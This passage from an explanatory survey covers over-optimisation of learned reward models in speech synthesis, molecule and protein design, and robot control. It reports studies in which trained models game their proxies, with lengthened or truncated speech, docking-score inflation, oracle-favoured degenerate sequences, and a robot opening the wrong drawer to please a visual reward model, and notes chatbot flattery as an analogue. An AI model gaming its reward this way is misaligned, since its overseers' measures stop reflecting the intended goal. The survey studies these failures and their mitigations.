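One copy of a model was trained on the kana reward and another on the ordinary character-based reward. On kanji chosen to test context-dependent readings, the error rate was 10.77% before training, 9.65% with the ordinary reward and 7.17% with the kana reward, about 26% lower than with the ordinary one. The recogniser used to measure these errors had also supplied the kana reward, so the model might only have learned to suit that recogniser. A separate recogniser gave error rates of 14.78% with the ordinary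 reward and 11.52% with the kana reward, a reduction of 22%, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

Without a KL penalty, however, the kana reward made the average output more than twice as long within a few thousand training steps, while the ordinary reward changed the length only moderately. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but drawn-out speech may make individual sounds easier to recognise. With a penalty strength of 0.04, the average length on the test sentences ended within 2% of the original, and voice similarity and predicted sound quality hardly changed. The researchers held no listening test, so these results don't rule out a flatter delivery.

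*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes the opposite exploit, in which a model got high rewards by ending its speech abruptly. Gradually increasing the optimisation strength and adjusting the learning rate made this much less common.

In speech editing, a user changes a few words in the transcript of a recording, and the model generates new audio for that part, which should match the rhythm and tone of the rest. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2026) scores this match by the average log-probability that a separate text-to-speech model assigns to the new audio tokens. Natural speech should score well, but silence and repetition may score better because they are more predictable. For example, silence would average −0.11 if each token had a probability of 0.9, while varied speech would average −1.61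 if each token had a probability of 0.2.

Ren and colleagues therefore added a reward for correct words, which silent output can't receive. They also set the whole reward to zero if the word error rate exceeded 20% or the length of the new part differed from its target by more than 20%. With the combined reward, error rates fell by 0.15 to 0.82 percentage points for insertions, deletions and substitutions. Fifteen people rated 90 samples for naturalness from 1 to 5, and average ratings rose by 0.07 to 0.15. These gains are small, but they show that the combined reward didn't lead to silence. Ren and colleagues report no run with the likelihood reward alone, so it remains a prediction that this reward would lead to silence or repetition.

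### Sound-quality and emotion scores

Predicted sound quality is easier to exploit than a transcript because there is no text to compare it with. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained small networks to slightly alter recordings to raise a predictor's score. They counted a success when the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure, such as word errors, got worse. The success rate, averaged over five networks per predictor, was 90% for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS.

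The changes were mild, and Alavi and Williamson held no listening test, so the figures measure how easily a score can rise without better audio, not how bad the audio becomes. They also trained a speech-denoising model to maximise SSL-MOS, without a KL penalty. The reward rose by 0.26, while PESQ, which compares the result with a clean recording, fell by 0.23, and a measure of distortion worsened by 6.1 decibels. NISQA also rose, so a developer who used it as the held-out measure would have missed the problem.

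Training the predictor to give exploited recordings lower scores reduced the fall in PESQ to 0.03, but the distortion was almost as bad as before. PESQ is also an imperfect measure of speech quality. Alavi and Williamson cite an earlier model that was optimised for PESQ and reached a record score, but did very badly in a listening test.

Emotion scores have a similar weakness. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found that a model trained to satisfy an emotion recogniser produced unnatural mouth clicks and harsh consonants. They retrained the recogniser with less certain labels, mixed recordings and small disturbances designed to mislead it. Twenty native Mandarin speakers then rated the speech from 1 to 5:

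| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained on the ordinary emotion reward | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained on the retrained emotion reward | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The ordinary reward made the speech more emotional but not more natural. Naturalness fell from 3.65 to 3.61, which is within the margin of error, so the ratings alone don't show that the clicks made the speech worse overall. The improvement from retraining the recogniser is clearer.

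### Scoring emphasis and realism

A program can check some aspects of prosody if the text specifies them. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) marked the words to stress with asterisks and used a recogniser that detects emphasis as well as words. Besides the usual rewards for correct words and voice similarity, they rewarded speech whose detected emphasis matched the marks. They trained only the part of the model that chooses how long the speech lasts. The emphasis reward favours keeping some variation in delivery.

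The score from a separate emphasis detector also rose, from 0.67 to 0.75. Listeners preferred the trained model's emphasis in 44% of comparisons with the version before reinforcement learning, and the earlier version's in 30%. But the two versions did equally well in a separate test of how human the speech sounded.

Naturalness is much harder to score because the same sentence can be delivered well in many ways, and the text doesn't specify which. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) had people rate thousands of synthetic conversations. When they split each conversation's raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.53. A speech model fine-tuned to predict the ratings reached 0.22, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given five rated examples, reached −0.05. Shen and colleagues did much better with a model that first describes pitch, loudness and timing and then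 reasons about them, but they needed human ratings to train it.

Cai and colleagues made the task easier by comparing each generated sentence with a recording of a person saying it. They call the scoring network a realism critic. To train it, they had listeners rank six speech generators, all reading the same sentences in the same voice, and put the human recordings at the top. The critic learned this ranking from four of the generators. It also learned to give lower scores as the pauses in a recording became shorter.

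A critic could match the listeners' ranking just by recognising each generator's sound. To discourage this, Cai and colleagues removed all the pauses from the recordings and trained the critic to give the generators similar scores on these edited versions. They also tested the critic on the two generators left out of training, and its scores agreed with the listeners' ranking.

Rewarding pauses created a new exploit, since a model could raise its score by speaking for longer. Cai and colleagues therefore penalised speech more than 35% longer than the human recording. On a fixed set of test sentences, speech length stayed within 6% of its starting value while the critic's scores improved.

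After training the model with rewards based on word errors and voice similarity, Cai and colleagues added the critic to those rewards. Across nine languages, the average error rate fell from 5.01% to 4.86%, so the critic didn't reduce accuracy. In a blind test, listeners rated the final model substantially higher than both earlier versions, although the paper doesn't give the ratings. The critic needs a human recording of every training sentence, and it was trained much more specifically on pauses than on pitch or loudness. Neither the critic nor the other measures would detect faults such as buzzing, which a listener would notice at once.

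## Molecules and proteins designed to satisfy a predictor

Chemists and biologists use generative models to propose new drugs, proteins and materials. In goal-directed design, a generator proposes a molecule, a predictor estimates its properties, and training or search pushes the generator towards molecules with better predictions. The predicted property is the proxy score, and the intended goal is a molecule that actually has that property. Checking this requires making the molecule and testing it in a laboratory, which takes far longer than the seconds a listener needs to judge a speech sample. Most researchers skip this slow and expensive step, so much of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from checking one predictor against another.

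### Steering towards a predicted property

Many generators write molecules one token at a time, as a chatbot does, using a text notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. The predictor usually learns from laboratory measurements of known molecules. Its input is often a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that records which small structural patterns a molecule contains. *PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) reports that early drug projects often have measurements for only hundreds to thousands of molecules. Estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules are often around 10^60, so nearly everything a generator could propose is new to the predictor.

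The standard recipe, which Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez (2026), in *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics*, trace back to 2017, resembles the training of chatbots. Developers train a generator on a large chemical database and keep a frozen copy as the reference model. In REINVENT, a widely used program, they then train the working copy p to minimise the average of

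[ log p_ref(x) + σ R(x) − log p(x) ]²,

where R(x) is the reward for molecule x and σ sets the reward's strength. If the expression in brackets has the same value for every molecule, p is the tilted distribution with a penalty strength of b = 1/σ. At σ = 100, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies a molecule's odds against another by exp(5), or about 148, even if the advantage is only an error in the predictor.

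A useful drug needs several properties at once, such as activity against its target, solubility and low toxicity. Developers usually convert each prediction to a desirability between 0 and 1 and then combine these numbers. If one molecule has desirabilities of 1.0 and 0.1 and another has 0.55 for both, their ordinary averages are equal, but their geometric means (here, the square root of the product) are 0.32 and 0.55. A generator rewarded with the geometric mean therefore gains less by raising one prediction at the expense of another. Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez also give no reward to molecules that closely resemble earlier ones, which discourages mode collapse.

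### Long tails that inflate docking scores

Docking software places a molecule in a three-dimensional model of a protein and estimates how well it binds. It is fast enough to score thousands of candidates, but its estimates are rough. Van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (*In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, 2025) ran the molecule generator REINVENT 4 with the score from the docking program DOCK 6 as the only reward. The highest-scoring molecules shared a core, to which the generator had attached long, flexible carbon chains. The chains raised the score by making extra contacts with the protein, but they also made the molecules harder to synthesise and probably less suitable as drugs.

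Liu and Liu (2026) report in their review, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, that adding atoms also inflates scores from AutoDock Vina, another common docking program. One remedy is to divide the score by the number of heavy atoms, meaning atoms other than hydrogen. For example, if a molecule with 25 heavy atoms scores 10, where higher is better, and adding a chain of eight heavy atoms raises the score to 11, the score per heavy atom falls from 0.40 to 0.33. Adding the chain therefore no longer improves the result. But a fragment with five heavy atoms and a score of 3 would now rank above both molecules, at 0.60 per heavy atom. Van den Broek and colleagues therefore combine this correction with limits on size, flexibility and chain length, and with a score for ease of synthesis. They warn that such limits can also exclude useful molecules.

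More accurate simulations of binding can take dozens of hours on a graphics processor for each molecule, so developers can use them to check a few final candidates but not to score every molecule during training.

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes another simple exploit. The reward compared a crystal's predicted energy with that of the most stable known alternatives, and it grew without limit as the energy fell below theirs. The generator learned to raise its reward by producing single-element crystals. The fix penalised all such crystals and withheld the reward where too few structures were known for a reliable comparison.

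### The control-model test

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a test for less obvious exploits. They used data on molecules tested against three proteins, called EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. For each protein, they split the data into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules and trained three predictors:

- The optimisation model learned from the first half and supplied the reward.
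- The model control learned from the same half, but with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

All three predictors were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the score is the fraction of trees that classify a molecule as active. Since the predictors were equally accurate and had the same task, chemists would normally treat them as interchangeable. An active molecule should therefore score highly on all three, while one whose high score comes from a quirk of the optimisation model should score highly only on that model. Disagreement between reward models is a warning sign in image training for the same reason.

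Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each protein. The optimisation score kept rising, while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. The gap was larger for the data control than for the model control, which suggests that peculiarities of the training data mattered more than the random seed. The generated molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Many contained features that a chemist would reject. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, lists reactive dienes and nitrogen–fluorine bonds as examples.

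Renz and colleagues recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. But the data held back for the control can't be used to improve the optimisation model. With only a few hundred measured molecules, holding back half of them could make the exploits worse.

### Whether the generator caused the gap

A gap between two predictors' scores can appear without any exploit. If the scores follow bell curves over ordinary molecules, with a correlation of 0.5, molecules that score 2 standard deviations above average on one predictor will score, on average, only 1 above on the other. For molecules that score 4 standard deviations above average on the first, the second score averages 2 above, so the gap doubles. Picking high-scoring molecules from a catalogue would produce the same gap.

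Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argued that this was what Renz and colleagues had found. They repeated the experiment but first set aside a tenth of each dataset to compare the predictors on molecules none of them had been trained on. To get smoother estimates, they enlarged this set tenfold with close variants of its molecules. The predictors already disagreed on these held-out molecules. For EGFR, those with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. Across the three datasets, the average difference between the two scores reached about 0.3 among the highest-scoring molecules.

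They then calculated which control scores to expect during a search. They divided the range of optimisation scores into 25 bins and, for each generated molecule, drew ten control scores at random from held-out molecules in the same bin. Repeating this for the whole population gave a range that should contain 95% of control scores if the predictors' scores differ no more for generated molecules than for held-out ones. The actual control scores never fell below this range.

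Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the predictors agreed from the start. For a new protein, ALDH1, they chose chemically similar molecules, paired them by structure and put one molecule from each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the old data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules at the end of every branch, which makes a random forest less sensitive to single examples. With the same three search methods, the optimisation and control scores stayed close together on both tasks.

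Langevin and colleagues show that a gap between predictors' scores doesn't by itself prove that a generator has exploited its predictor. Researchers also need to know how much the predictors disagree about ordinary molecules with equally high scores. The generators in the original experiment may still have exploited their predictors, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. The expected ranges rest on very little data. The EGFR dataset had only 40 active molecules, so a random tenth of it would contain about four, and variants of the same molecules add little independent evidence. The method also provides no direct comparison for generated molecules that score higher than any held-out one.

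The two new tasks changed the starting point of the search as well as the predictors. Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of ChEMBL, a large database of molecules. Langevin and colleagues started from the held-out molecules, which resemble the predictors' training data. They argue that this is the correct way to use such methods, but the scores may have agreed partly because the search began among molecules similar to the training data, where an exploit is harder to find.

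Agreement between predictors also did not guarantee sensible chemistry. In both new tasks, one of the search methods produced chemically undesirable molecules, with repeated tetrazole rings and chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three predictors were random forests using the same fingerprints, so they could make the same errors. The control-model test would miss these because it detects only errors that differ between predictors.

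The dispute is partly about whether to blame the predictor or the search. Over-optimisation requires both a flawed predictor and a search strong enough to find its flaws, so the search can be unsafe even if the predictor is at fault. Neither experiment measured the true activity of a generated molecule, so neither shows whether further optimisation makes the molecules better or worse, which is what matters in practice.

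### Simulated assays and second predictors

Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, simulated the missing true values. A specially initialised neural network replaced the laboratory and assigned every possible molecule a "real" value, much as the gold reward model replaced people in the chatbot experiments. The researchers trained predictors on a small sample of these values, generated molecules to satisfy the predictors, and looked up the true values of the best-scoring ones. Many of these molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had performed excellently in ordinary tests on known molecules. The experiment can't give the error rate of a real drug project, because the network is not a biological assay.

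Researchers now often score finished molecules with a second predictor. Lawrence and colleagues used a random forest to choose molecules and a separate neural network, MiniMol, to score the final ones. The second score can expose molecules that score highly only because of a quirk in the random forest.

Other researchers check whether their ranking of generators changes with a different predictor. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) reports that its method ranked first under all three predictors it used, and *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its main conclusion also held with a different predictor. In all three studies, the alternative predictors were trained on the same data as the original. The checks therefore provide little evidence about errors in the data, and a ranking can stay the same even if every generator's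 molecules are much worse than predicted.

### Staying where the predictions are reliable

A KL penalty keeps a generator close to the molecules it used to produce, but the predictor may be unreliable for many of those. Keeping the generator within the predictor's applicability domain addresses this problem. This domain is the region of chemical space where the predictor's estimates reach a given level of reliability, and chemists usually define it by similarity to the predictor's training data.

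*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) defines the domain using Tanimoto similarity, the number of fingerprint patterns that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. If they share 30 of the 50 patterns found in either molecule, their similarity is 0.6. A molecule lies inside the domain if its similarity to the closest training molecule is at least ρ, a threshold called the reliability level. Raising ρ makes the predictions more trustworthy but the domain smaller.

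When a generator optimises several properties, each predictor has its own training data and therefore its own domain of reliable predictions. If the reliability thresholds are all high, these domains may not overlap, leaving no molecule that meets every threshold. If the thresholds are low, the generator can again produce molecules for which the predictions are unreliable. Suitable thresholds can't be known in advance because they depend on which molecules the generator finds.

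Yoshizawa and colleagues' program, DyRAMO, searches for the thresholds by running the whole design process repeatedly. In each run, a molecule that lies inside every domain receives a reward equal to the weighted geometric mean of its desirabilities, and any other molecule receives zero. For example, if the thresholds are 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, a molecule with similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45 lies inside every domain. If its desirabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with equal weights, its reward is 0.76. If its last similarity were 0.40, below the threshold of 0.43, its reward would be zero.

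After each run, DyRAMO rates the chosen thresholds by

(geometric mean of the scaled reliability levels) × (average reward of the best 10% of molecules).

The scaling converts each reliability level to a number between 0 and 1, and users can make it stricter for properties that matter more to them. A run gets a low rating if its thresholds are strict but its molecules are poor, or if its molecules have excellent predictions but are far from the data. With three properties and 80 possible thresholds for each, there are 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tries ten at random, then uses Bayesian optimisation to pick 30 more that look promising given the results so far. In the test below, the rating reached about 0.38, whereas with purely random choices it stayed between 0 and 0.2.

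The test was to design inhibitors of EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, that would also resist breakdown by the body and pass through cell membranes. DyRAMO selected reliability levels of 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The best designs had a predicted pIC50 above 8, meaning a concentration below 10 nanomolar should halve the protein's activity. They also contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the reliability limits, the generated molecules also had good predicted values, but they were far from the training data and unlike any known EGFR inhibitor.

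In a further test, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and the generator rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. This is encouraging but less surprising than it sounds. Gefitinib could earn a reward only because similar molecules remained in the training data, and the generator may have seen it among the 224,153 molecules in its own, separate training set. In a harder test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, to reduce the overlap between domains. The generator rediscovered some of the removed inhibitors, whose measured pIC50 values were about 7 to 8. Some of the designs therefore work, but the proportion is unknown because nobody made or tested the new ones.

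The method also depends on similar molecules having similar properties. There are many exceptions, called activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in activity. Near a cliff, a prediction can be badly wrong even for a molecule well inside the applicability domain. With 13 properties instead of three, DyRAMO had to use low reliability levels for most of them, so its protection was weakest on the kind of problem that drug developers usually face.

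### Protein and DNA sequences

Designers of proteins and DNA face the same problem with longer strings. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and DNA is a chain built from four bases, written A, C, G and T. Researchers call the predictor an oracle, although its answers are only estimates. In *Design by adaptive sampling*, Brookes and Listgarten (2018) derived an influential design method that assumes the oracle's predictions are correct on average. They criticised earlier methods for staying too close to their initial data, which could stop them exploring better designs. However, if the oracle is unreliable far from its own data, a method that searches there can favour designs that the oracle overrates.

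Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested how far the apparent quality of 12 design methods depends on the oracle. One task was to make green fluorescent protein (GFP) glow more brightly. Each method produced batches of 128 sequences, which three commonly used oracles then scored. The table shows how six of the methods ranked by their best score, and how many of their sequences passed a set of biophysical checks described below:

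| Method | Design Bench oracle | TAPE oracle | ESM-1b oracle | Sequences passing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1 | 1 | 3 | over 85% |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 2 | 4 | over 85% |
| MINs | 3 | 5 | 8 | over 85% |
| GFN-AL | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5% |
| CMA-ES | 11 | 11 | 12 | 0% |
| BO-qEI | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0% |

The two methods that ranked highest under ESM-1b were among the three worst under the other oracles, and almost none of their sequences passed the checks. Even retraining one oracle with a different random seed could change which method ranked first, and three different methods did so over five seeds of the Design Bench oracle. A researcher who trained a single oracle could therefore report a new best method only because of the seed.

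On a task to design 50-base DNA sequences that make cells produce more of a protein, the rankings were more stable but no more trustworthy. BootGen came first under all five seeds, yet fewer than 30% of its sequences passed the checks. The oracle was trained on about 260,000 sequences, a tiny fraction of the 4^50 possible ones. It gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences of all A or all T, although the highest score of any measured sequence was 0.73. Maximising this oracle's score therefore pushes a generator towards sequences that repeat a single base, and agreement between seeds won't reveal the error if every copy of the oracle makes it.

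Surana and colleagues confirmed that oracles of this kind fail on unfamiliar sequences. They used a much smaller problem, for which laboratories had measured all 65,536 DNA sequences of eight bases. They trained an oracle on 1% of these sequences and compared its predictions for the rest with the measurements. The errors were largest for the best and worst sequences. Designers care most about the best ones, so an oracle's average accuracy overstates its usefulness to them.

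Their proposed checks compare simple properties of a designed sequence with those of real ones. For DNA, these properties are how many of the four bases appear, the percentage of G and C, and the length of runs of a single base. For proteins, they are weight, the share of ring-shaped (aromatic) amino acids, the pH at which the protein has no net charge, how strongly it repels water, and its estimated stability. A sequence passes if each property falls within the middle 99% of values in a reference dataset.

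These checks catch an all-A sequence, but passing them is weak evidence that a design works. Most of the protein measures depend on which amino acids a sequence contains and hardly at all on their order. Shuffling the amino acids of GFP would barely change these measures but would almost certainly stop the protein from glowing. The results also depend on which sequences the designs are compared with. On the DNA task, six methods did well when Surana and colleagues compared the methods' sequences with the task's own data, but much worse when they compared them with natural human sequences. The checks are best used to discard implausible designs before a more expensive test. Surana and colleagues did not test in the laboratory whether designs that passed were more likely to work.

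### Laboratory results

Liu and Liu's review found that most papers on molecule generators evaluate them only with computer measures. The most common are validity (the share of outputs that are possible molecules), uniqueness (the share that differ from each other) and novelty (the share absent from the training data). Renz and colleagues showed that a generator can score well on all three and still be useless. They deliberately built a useless one, AddCarbon, which inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule, and it scored 100% for validity, 99.9% for uniqueness and 100% for novelty.

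Two drug projects are well-known exceptions. In 2019, a generator trained partly with reinforcement learning designed inhibitors of the protein DDR1. Two worked in tests on cells, and one also had favourable pharmacokinetics in mice. Rentosertib, a drug candidate for lung scarring from an AI-enabled discovery programme, has since been tested in a phase 2a clinical trial with published results. Liu and Liu point out that both projects came from the same industrial group. The projects show that generated molecules can work, but two successes aren't enough to estimate how often optimised molecules fail.

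Some protein designers optimise sequences against a structure predictor, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. The proxy score is the network's confidence in a shape, and the goal is a protein that folds into that shape. In 2021, Anishchenko and colleagues started from random sequences and changed them until a predictor called trRosetta gave a sharply defined structure. They made 129 of these proteins in bacteria, and 27 (21%) were well-behaved and gave measurements consistent with the predicted structure.

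Later work suggests that some failures came from the sequences rather than the shapes. In 2022, Dauparas and colleagues reported that proteins optimised against AlphaFold, a more accurate predictor, were mostly insoluble when bacteria produced them. The researchers kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences with ones from ProteinMPNN, a network trained to propose natural-looking sequences for a given shape. Many of the redesigned proteins were soluble. AlphaFold's confidence was therefore a better guide to which shapes were possible than to which sequences would work in a cell.

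BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this finding to design proteins that bind a chosen target. It optimises a sequence against AlphaFold, redesigns the parts that don't touch the target with a version of ProteinMPNN, and filters the results before anyone makes them. Between 10% and 100% of the tested designs bound, depending on the target. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 21% for trRosetta, because the laboratory tests differed and BindCraft had already filtered out its least promising designs.

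## A robot trained on a visual reward that acts on the wrong object

A robot's policy is the program that turns its camera images into movements. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced diffusion policies, in which this program is a generative model. Given the latest images, the model denoises random numbers into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, takes new images and generates another sequence.

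A diffusion policy usually learns first by imitating demonstrations, and developers can then improve it with reinforcement learning. The reward increasingly comes from a visual reward model, which scores a video of the robot against a written instruction. The goal is for the robot to do what the instruction asks, which is much easier to check than whether a new molecule works, because a simulator records where every object ends up. Researchers can therefore count each kind of failure separately, and doing so revealed a problem that the success rate alone would have hidden.

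### Opening the wrong drawer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, Robometer, on more than a million videos, mostly of robots. Given a video and an instruction, it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. An earlier reward model, RoboReward, had often given its highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, so training reinforced the mistake. To discourage this, Liang and colleagues also paired videos with instructions for other tasks and trained Robometer to predict zero progress for those pairs.

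Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer still makes this kind of mistake. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the robot made little progress with either drawer.

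The initial policy had learned only from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained it with PPO, treating each denoising step as a decision, as *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) does. In five training runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the video. In five others, it was the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. They also ran the initial policy and three policies of each kind on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training:

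| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points, and the small rise in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose in every Robometer run and in three further runs. The Robometer and true-completion groups differed only in their reward, so the reward must have caused the increase.

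Training on two other rewards led to the same problem. RoboReward-8B, the larger version of RoboReward, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. Robometer's developers recommend a different reward from its success score, which adds up predicted progress and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Training on it raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

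### Why two ordinary checks passed

Before training, developers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures. They often measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on 512 attempts by the initial policy.

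However, the AUROC was only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

AUROC for all failures = λ × (AUROC for wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC for other failures),

where λ is the proportion of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424, or 0.17. The AUROC for other failures was 0.914, which gives

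0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, because most of the failures were easy to recognise.

The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training, and here it did. Neither this check nor an accuracy test reveals a failure that becomes more common as the success rate rises. Both are still useful. Tracking the success rate can catch some flawed rewards, as in a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that more accurate reward models trained more successful robots.

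To find out why Robometer made the mistake, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer therefore distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. Its training with mismatched instructions probably failed to prevent this because those instructions came from different tasks, which are often easy to tell apart without identifying the exact object.

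Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) creates such examples by editing videos of successful attempts so that the robot handles the wrong object or the target is replaced. It then trains its reward model to assign negative progress to these videos.

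### Which outcomes become more common

It might seem that training would favour wrong-object failures only if they scored higher than successes. The tilted distribution shows that this isn't necessary. Tilting multiplies the probability of an attempt with proxy score r by exp(r/b)/Z, where b is the penalty strength. Adding up all attempts with the same outcome c gives

new share of c = (old share of c) × M_c / Z,

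where M_c is the average of exp(r/b) over the initial policy's attempts with that outcome, and Z is the average over all its attempts. The outcome becomes more common if M_c is greater than Z. When optimisation is weak, r/b is small and exp(r/b) is approximately 1 + r/b, so

M_c / Z ≈ 1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all attempts) / b.

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its mean score is above the overall mean. Shapira and colleagues had derived the same condition for flattery in chatbots, but with only two outcomes. The drawer task has a third outcome with low scores, so successes and wrong-object failures can both become more common as it becomes rarer.

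On the drawer task, mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose that every attempt received exactly the mean score for its outcome. Tilting would then give these shares:

| Penalty strength b | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
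| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% |

Successes score higher than wrong-object failures throughout, yet the share of wrong-object failures more than doubles. It peaks at 37% near b = 0.11, when few other failures remain. Beyond that point, further optimisation mainly replaces wrong-object failures with successes, but successes score only 0.03 higher, so the optimisation must be very strong to make much difference. The row for b = 0.5 is close to the actual result of training on Robometer.

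Luo and colleagues also tested policies with the same random seeds before and after training, so they could see how the outcome of each attempt changed. They did this for a second initial policy, which had already received some training on scores from both reward models. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than acting on the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

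Actual Robometer scores vary within each outcome and, as with flattery, the highest ones matter most under strong optimisation. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts by this second policy and the policies trained from it, 13 were wrong-object failures. A separate experiment kept the denoising network fixed and trained only the choice among 24 sequences of starting noise. Two GRPO runs concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, and the other run gave similar results. Success fell as the proxy score rose, as in the chatbot experiments. In the main drawer experiment, by contrast, the policy had hacked its reward but was not over-optimised as measured by its success rate.

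### Predictions for a stacking task

Luo and colleagues made predictions for another task before training, because an explanation fitted to one experiment may not hold for another. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or almost the same red as the target.

The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the target with the near-red decoy, the robot still took about the same proportion of cubes from each position. If training makes such a policy favour one position, the robot will stack the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Wrong stacks therefore trade off against correct stacks rather than against all other outcomes, so the rule predicts that wrong stacks will increase only if their mean score is higher than that of correct stacks.

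With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. This led to different predictions for different placements:

| Placement | Mean score, wrong stacks | Mean score, correct stacks | Predicted increase in wrong stacks? | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
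| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training on true success removed wrong stacks in the first placement, so the task didn't make them unavoidable. In the other two placements, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. The last placement helped because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy chose one position for both decoy colours, and on average the target's position scored higher.

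Applying the rule requires knowing which outcomes compete. In the second placement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison because they had studied how the initial policy selected cubes, but doing so may be harder with a policy that performs hundreds of tasks.

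### Checking a reward before training

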